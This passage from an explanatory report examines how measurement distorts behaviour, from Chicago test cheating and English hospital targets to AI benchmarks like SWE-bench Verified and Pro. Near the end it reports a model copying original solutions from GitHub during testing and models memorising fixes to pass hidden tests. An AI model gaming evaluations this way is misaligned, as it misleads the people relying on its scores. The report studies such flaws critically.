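A gap this large would still be hard to explain by model choice alone. Human time may also be a weaker guide to success in OpenAI's work than in METR's suite. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks of around three hours and 80% of 12-minute tasks, a rough calculation puts the slope of the success curve at about 0.4, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. The curve is probably flatter because real tasks also differ in how clear the request is and how much background they require.

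METR has also looked for the effect across a whole company. According to Newsroom America, METR's study of Anthropic concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

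### From the sample to the job

The main advantage of a work sample is that we can judge it without settling what reasoning is or whether a language model does it. A landlord can use a sound lease written by a model, whatever process produced it. Hiring research gives some support for using work samples to assess people, but they predicted job performance hardly better than general ability tests did, and the measures of performance were themselves poor.

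Unlike broad tests of language understanding, GDPval also has a defined list to sample from. O*NET describes the tasks that make up each occupation, and the published part of GDPval covers 208 of them. But OpenAI's experts chose examples from their own work that fitted into a single self-contained request, rather than drawing tasks at random from the list. The published part also has only five tasks per occupation. With a win rate near one half, the standard error for a single occupation could be as high as 22 percentage points, so it would take far more data to show that AI has caught up with lawyers or nurses.

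A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but a job is more than a set of separate tasks. If each step of a ten-step project has a 90% chance of success, the whole project will succeed only 35% of the time unless someone notices the errors. Someone also has to decide which tasks are worth doing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce. METR rejects that reading too, partly because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

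To predict how well a model will do the rest of a job, an employer needs some idea of how skill at one task relates to skill at another. Experience has given employers a workable idea of this for people. For example, a lawyer who drafts good contracts can usually also tell when a client has misunderstood one. The evidence for models is mixed. Tests that imitate paid work did not form a clearly separate factor from other benchmarks, which suggests that general ability matters to both. But in OpenAI's own research, agents did very well at monitoring and badly at a kind of programming that the same engineers might do on the same day.

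A firm can reduce the problem by sampling its own work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases, and found that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Roig works for the company that makes the test. Nearly all the models were downloadable, so the best commercial systems might be more consistent. Even a perfect sample of this year's tasks would be an uncertain guide to next year's, once staff have given the easy ones to the model and kept the rest.

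## How organisations change when they are measured

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws predict that a score will become less reliable once someone's job, budget or reputation depends on it, but they don't explain how this happens or whether the pressure also does some good. Studies of schools, hospitals and firms describe several responses. Some people cheat, which changes only the score. Others shift effort away from work that the score doesn't measure. An organisation can also redefine its goal so that staff treat a better score as success in itself. Sometimes people do the job better, as intended.

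### Why a weak reward can be better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Teachers paid by test results, for example, may spend less time developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In earlier economic models, the employee usually had a single task, so a stronger reward could only lead to more work.

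In an invented example, a teacher spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and 10 hours on reasoning, which it doesn't. Each extra hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. An hour on basic skills is worth £6 to the school. The school considers paying a bonus for each hour's worth of test results. For every £3 added to the bonus rate, the teacher would spend 4 more hours on basic skills and 2 fewer on reasoning.

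| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Net gain if an hour of reasoning is worth £0 | Net gain if it is worth £6 | Net gain if it is worth £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £3 | 14 | 8 | £18 | £6 | −£6 |
| £6 | 18 | 6 | £24 | £0 | −£24 |

The net gain is the value of the added hours, minus the value of the lost hours and the cost to the teacher of the extra effort (£6 with the smaller bonus, £24 with the larger). The best bonus is £6 if reasoning has no value and £3 if it is as valuable as basic skills. If reasoning is twice as valuable, the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

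(The hours and costs follow from a total cost of effort of ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours on the two tasks. The last term reflects the teacher's enjoyment of some of the work.)

The general rule for this case is

best bonus = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × s).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an hour spent on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and k is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained (0.5 here). The denominator allows for luck, using the teacher's dislike of risk (r), the variance of the test's random error (σ²), and the extra bonus needed to get one more hour (s, £0.75 here). If r × σ² is 4/3, the denominator is 2 and the £3 bonus falls to £1.50. If teaching basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, k would be negative and the bonus should be larger.

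Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in the extreme case where the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can move effort freely between tasks. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder in a hurry may neglect the details. Another solution is to give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with fixed pay.

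All of this assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a reward. If the teacher taught reasoning only for money, a fixed wage would give them no reason to teach it. The teaching example also assumes that test results depend only on teaching and chance, so the teacher cannot fake them.

### Altered answers in Chicago

Teachers can fake test results. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They used pupils' answers to every question on yearly multiple-choice tests from 1993 to 2000, and gave each classroom two scores.

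One score measured suspicious fluctuations. It added the square of a classroom's percentile rank for gains this year to the square of one minus its rank the following year, because gains from cheating should disappear when the pupils move on. A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th the next gets 0.95² + 0.90², or 1.71 out of 2. If it is at the 50th percentile the next year, it gets 0.95² + 0.50², or 1.15. The other score measured suspicious answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

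The two scores are almost unrelated in honest classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms scored high on both than this would predict. They estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cut-offs, which they summarise as at least 4% to 5%. The true figure is probably higher, because the method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half a class. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers with the same gains.

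In spring 2002, the school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. These are the average gains since the previous spring, in the test's own units:

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in Chicago | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |
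| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In maths, classes whose teachers had probably cheated and classes whose teachers were probably good had almost the same official gains, about 30 and 29 points. The difference showed only on a retest that nobody had a chance to manipulate, where the first group lost 10.7 points and the second 3.3. The classes in the third row looked ordinary on the official test, but the retest suggests that cheating had hidden poor teaching.

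Cheating depended on the stakes. After new leaders made the tests much more important in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. It was also less common in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count towards the official results.

Jacob and Levitt cite other studies in which schools moved time away from untested subjects or placed more pupils in special education. Their method would not detect either practice. They also cite several studies suggesting that such accountability policies can raise achievement.

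### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the English health service published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for its local organisations, called trusts. The ratings depended mainly on a few key targets, many for waiting times, and managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results with what audits and inquiries had found.

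The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By spring 2004 the figure was 5.3%, even though more people were using the departments. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a rough comparison. In March 2003, 10% of patients on waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while England reported almost none.

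Patient surveys suggest that part of the improvement was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in emergency departments rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, and faulty memories are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some trusts falsified their data. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and an inspectorate found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times. In accurate records, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes. Auditors also found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

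Other trusts shifted effort towards measured work, as the multitask model predicts. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured emergency waiting times. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target but were a far more valuable use of each clinic hour. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

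Trusts could also satisfy a target's wording without helping anyone. When they had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

In the studies Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of trusts had gamed a target. Nobody had audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement remained after accounting for gaming and neglected work. The comparison with the rest of the UK strongly suggests that the targets achieved something. It is much less clear that three-star hospitals gave better care. One study they cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

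### Law schools and their ranking

In Chicago and in the English hospitals, most people could still tell the target from the purpose of the work. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines what happens when that distinction fades. They interviewed deans, teachers and administrators at American law schools about the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. At the time, a school's reputation among academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of its score, selectivity 25%, graduate employment 20% and resources 15%.

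Schools shifted effort towards improving these numbers. Many offered scholarships to applicants with high admission test scores instead of those who needed the money. Some put lower-scoring applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking did not count. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to record their jobs and less time advising students.

Espeland and Sauder argue more broadly that the ranking changed what people at the schools meant by a good law school. Schools had once pursued different aims, such as training local lawyers or admitting people who had started their careers late. The ranking put them all on one scale, where a school with an unusual mission appeared only as a low-ranked school. Deans who disliked the formula still had to explain every drop to alumni and university presidents.

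A ranking can also be self-fulfilling. Few people who fill in the reputation survey know every school, so last year's ranking can influence their answers. Strong applicants prefer higher-ranked schools, which raises those schools' test scores the following year. The ranking may then predict the quality of a school's students quite well, partly because it influenced where they enrolled. Borsboom's definition requires the attribute to cause the score, but here causation also runs in the other direction.

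The ranking made schools easier to compare and encouraged them to take graduates' employment seriously. Interviews can show how people came to think about their work, but without unranked schools for comparison, they cannot show how much of the change the ranking caused.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

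| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The pull requests got bigger, so developers were probably not cheating in the easiest way, by splitting the same work into more pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The timing also counts against gaming, because output hardly changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

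He and colleagues estimate AI's effect by comparing each developer with others whose AI use did not change in the same months. This gives a rise of about 1.5 times, compared with 2.09 times for the company as a whole. The rest of the increase happened across the company at once, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of adoption's effect. Still, a substantial part of the increase looks like real work.

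The extra work fell on reviewers, whose work the target didn't count. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

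This looks like what the multitask model predicts, but AI might have caused it even without a target. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A comparison with a similar company that had the same tools but no target would help separate the two causes.

### From code to software that people use

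Real extra work can also add little to the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at each stage of production:

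| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The measured gain is therefore 180% in commits but 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more of one does little to make up for less of the other.

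If code and human effort have equal weight in producing the next stage's output, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, doubling the code while human effort stays the same multiplies output by (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. An unlimited supply of code would multiply it by only about 1.26.

The number of new apps also grew on most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, so 30% could understate the gain.

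As far as the study shows, nobody had ordered these developers to produce more commits. A measure taken early in production can greatly overstate the final result even when everyone is honest. The software company targeted the number of pull requests, and a pull request is also far from a finished product. Doubling that number may have brought customers a much smaller improvement.

### Training on the test task

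AI developers face similar incentives when buyers compare models by their benchmark scores. They can raise a score without seeing the test questions, by training a model on similar questions or choosing the training data that produces the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and don't consider it malpractice. It is more like giving a class plenty of practice papers, but some models get far more practice than others, which makes their scores harder to compare.

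Researchers compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a maths test. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 did better than older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and tested it again. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

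They also reproduced the effect by giving only some of the older models this kind of practice. Those models scored 9 points ahead of the rest on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. This lead also disappeared when all the models then got the same further training.

Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, newer models did no better when the researchers scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to produce it after the question. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, the newer models did better, apparently because they had improved at taking multiple-choice tests.

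The advantage can still be real, because practice on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths. A customer who wants to use a model immediately should also care how well it does without further training. But the result does undermine the claim that newer models learned more from the same computing power, and it offers one explanation for why release date accounts for so much of the general factor in benchmark scores. The models in the main comparison are all old now, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

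*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make later models equally familiar with the task, and found similar results. Specialised versions of one maths model had beaten the original by 27% on average, but almost the whole gap disappeared after this step. But models trained on the output of DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept their lead, so some training produces gains that practice with the test format cannot explain.

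### Why rankings can survive

Years of competition do not always ruin a benchmark. ImageNet should have been one of the worst cases, but when Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt its test set, as described earlier, models kept nearly the same order even though accuracy fell. Each percentage point a model had gained on the old images went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If developers had merely been tuning their models to the old test images, the later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues thought scores fell mostly because the new images were slightly harder.

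The ImageNet result is consistent with the experiment on language models. Most ImageNet competitors trained on the same official pictures, whereas developers of language models choose their own data. In the experiment, rankings were misleading when models had different preparation for the test, and equal preparation removed the distortion. Repeated use of a test may therefore do less harm than unequal preparation for it. Developers can also distort a ranking by testing many versions and publishing the best, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

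Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the language-model experiment, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". One possible fix is to give all models equal training before each test, but outsiders can do this only if developers let them train the models, and many of the best models are closed.

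### Who decides what counts as progress

Even a fair ranking rewards only the abilities that someone chose to test. Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that this gives a few well-funded companies and elite institutions too much power over AI research. High scores bring prestige, citations and public trust. Competing for them requires more and more computing power, data and engineering, so the rewards increasingly go to organisations that are already rich. Other researchers have to work on the same problems or risk being ignored.

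In their example, most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and data for other languages costs money to collect. Paying for that data doesn't raise a developer's score, so models stay worse in those languages, and researchers who work on those languages get less attention. No one has to intend this result. Branford and Kraft call it a structural injustice, the philosopher Iris Marion Young's term for harm that arises from many people's ordinary and individually defensible choices. Something similar happened to law schools with unusual missions, but here it affects a whole field.

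Branford and Kraft also mention FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems made by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft object that outsiders had to trust a company that had paid for the test and stood to gain from the result. They don't show that OpenAI broke the promise.

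Branford and Kraft's argument relies on earlier studies and philosophy, and it includes no estimate of how research would differ without benchmarks. Companies might neglect small languages even without benchmarks, because fewer paying customers speak them. Branford and Kraft also go too far in calling many benchmarks largely useless, since a test can misrepresent "reasoning" and still rank models well on the task it contains.

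Branford and Kraft argue that few new benchmarks become standards, and that only large companies can turn a high score into a widely used product, even though anyone can publish a benchmark or enter a model. Public tests have sometimes helped outsiders. In 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards. But few universities could afford to train a leading language model today.

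## SWE-bench: a coding test that became a release standard

SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can fix real problems in existing software. From 2024, AI companies routinely quoted scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, when they released a new model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that buyers had also come to use external benchmark scores routinely when choosing a model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created Verified, asked other developers to stop reporting scores on it and recommended a replacement. In July it withdrew that recommendation.

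### From a bug report to a pass or fail

The tasks come from GitHub, where users of open-source programs report problems, called issues, and programmers submit fixes as pull requests, usually with tests. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks based on issues from 12 Python projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests.

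Two sets of tests decide the result. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while those in the second pass on the old code and should keep passing. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The first set would test that date, and the second would test that other dates, such as 31 December, still work. A model that fixes the leap-year crash but breaks 31 December fails the task and gets no partial credit.

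OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists flaws in the original set. Some tests demanded details the issue never mentioned, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed only because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Of these 500, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) count 161 in *SWE-Bench Pro* that needed a change of only one or two lines.

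### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
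|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Too wide: the tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. One of pylint's tools draws diagrams of the classes in a program, and a user asked for the diagrams to show the type of each variable. The programmer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, although the user's request doesn't mention it. A model could produce perfect diagrams with a function called something else and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking any diagrams.

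One problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, has tests that check more than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. For example, with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, x = 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 289 both leave remainder 0. The task describes only this bug, but the original pull request also resolved two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

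Both flaws arose because the programmers wrote these tests to check their own pull requests, and nobody at the time needed tests that would accept every other correct solution.

OpenAI's audit examined problems that o3 kept failing, so it could find tests that reject correct code but was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong code. Problems whose tests were too weak to catch a bad fix would probably have been among the 362 that o3 solved reliably, and nobody re-examined those.

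### Fixes that models remembered

OpenAI also found that its newer model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework it was repairing, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The task is set just before that version, so the model was using training data about a later release.

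OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix, and 15 turns to draw out any memorised material. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a bug in how Django checks usernames.

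An interrogator that knows the answer can reveal it by accident, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks were affected. The examples prove that all three models had seen some of the material, but the number of tasks could be five or two hundred. They also don't prove that a model that recalled a fix under questioning would have failed the task if it hadn't seen the fix before.

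### Scores above the ceiling

If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that limit, so scores would have risen more slowly even if models were improving as fast as before.

Six weeks after the audit, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9%, averaged over five trials, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 470 of the 500 problems. Even if the model solved all 418 problems not found to be flawed, it must have passed at least 51 or 52 of the 82 flawed ones, or about 63%.

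So 84% was not a true ceiling. OpenAI had called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still solve some of them with a lucky or well-informed guess. For example, it might well guess the name `get_annotation` from pylint's naming habits. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives the group's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. The remaining explanation is that models had memorised the original fixes, including the function names the tests require.

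Anthropic tested for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the tested model had copied it from memory. It then removed the problems where this probability was above a cut-off and recalculated the scores. The main cut-off removed 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, but thought Mythos Preview might have memorised some of the harder problems.

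This is reasonable evidence about the gap between two models, but weaker evidence about the 93.9% itself, because the check looks for copied code and comments. A model that remembered only the name `get_annotation` and wrote everything else itself would probably pass both the check and the test.

Conclusions that depend on the exact distance from 100% are even less reliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the scores into METR's time horizons, which turned the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% into one from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because the results could be almost anything if nobody knows the highest achievable score.

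### The replacement

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement, to avoid both problems. To prevent contamination, Deng and colleagues took public code only from projects with licences such as the GPL, which they expected to keep the code out of commercial training data. They also bought private code from start-ups. They divided the 1,865 tasks into a public set of 731, a commercial set of 276 whose code they keep private, and a held-out set of 858 for checking later whether developers had tuned their models to the public set. To prevent unfair failures, they added a list of requirements to each task and named any functions the tests would call. The tasks are also larger, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files.

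Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Deng and colleagues' own paper gives 43.6% for the best model they tested, presumably with different settings. The starting point is therefore debatable, but the rise is steep from either figure.

OpenAI then audited the public set. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

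Some of the flaws were the same as in Verified. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to keep names exactly as found, so two tested systems returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Other flaws made tasks easier to pass. One task asked for a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from repeating work. Its tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

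### How to score 80% when 30% is broken

A model that failed every broken task could not score much above 70%. The best score was 80.3%, which is 587 tasks, so some of the passes must have come from broken ones:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks the best model passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main flaw was weak tests | 30 | 69 |

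The third row assumes that the model passed every sound task, so the true figures are probably higher. Weak tests like those for the cache, which accept incomplete fixes, explain some of these passes. But even if the model passed every task in the last row, at least 26 more passes in the first column and 36 in the second came from tasks with some other main flaw, such as a hidden requirement. On those tasks, the model must have guessed what the tests required, learned it in training, or found it while working on the task.

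*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed only 237 of them. The other 114 are worth nearly 16 percentage points on the 731-task test. This problem differs from contamination because the model looked up the answers during the test. Testers can prevent it by cutting off internet access and deleting the project's later history from the files. Epoch AI does both when it runs Verified.

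A score of 80.3% can therefore include passes for incomplete or copied work and leave out correct work that the tests rejected. These two errors may not cancel out, and their sizes may differ between models.

### Did OpenAI withdraw because it was losing?

Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news item whose headline begins "Double standards?!", reports complaints about the timing, since OpenAI had rejected the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI published the audit on 8 July and released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, later that week.

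OpenAI stood to gain from a change of test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 in Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents when the index replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE. That moved it past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

But Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's announcement, because models had been copying solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI was also already behind in April, when Anthropic reported SWE-bench Pro scores of 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 57.7% for GPT-5.4, yet OpenAI kept recommending the benchmark for another three months. The best evidence comes from Scale AI, which had reason to defend its own test. In October, its researchers, working with Reflection AI, published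 a new version that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Many of the repairs were minor changes to the grading files, so that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, but it gives little reason to think OpenAI had exaggerated.

The flaws were real, whatever OpenAI's motives, but the critics have a point that a company has more reason to audit a test on which it is doing badly. If every company does this, which tests fall out of use will depend partly on who is scoring badly on them. As Ganhotra complains, OpenAI also made its audit harder to check by publishing the totals without saying which tasks it considered broken.

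### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a fair set of tests checks only whether code works. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also care whether other people can read and change the code later. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

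The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had accepted all 47 at the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would accept a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7). About half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or did not fix the problem at all.

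The comparison disadvantages the models because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the maintainers' complaints. But the comparison also favours the models, since METR told the maintainers not to object if a solution lacked its own tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

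METR's study also gives a rough check on OpenAI's first audit. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem. That seems low next to OpenAI's results, but with so few problems the true share could be as high as 19%, and a test can be unfair without having wrongly rejected any of the solutions the maintainers saw.

Newer benchmarks are meant to test what maintainers care about. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions against criteria for whether a project should accept them, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on it, but 96.9% on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of its tasks, compared with 99.1% on the repaired Pro. Stricter grading is only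 one possible cause of these large gaps. FrontierCode's tasks are also bigger, and Cognition sells a coding agent. Real-SWE has ten tasks, so its scores could have a standard error of up to 15 points.

### What contamination can and cannot explain

Contamination can explain how a model passes a test that depends on a name the task doesn't state, and it could also explain why a model does worse on code it has never seen. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 15.7% of the commercial ones, which use start-ups' code. The gap could also be because the start-ups' code is harder to work with or because the settings differed. The held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they are the same kind as the public ones.

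It is a poor explanation for why benchmarks stop being useful in general, because models can reach the top of a test they have never seen just by being good enough at it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the top models score too close together for the test to separate them. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index is

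S = e^(−R²),

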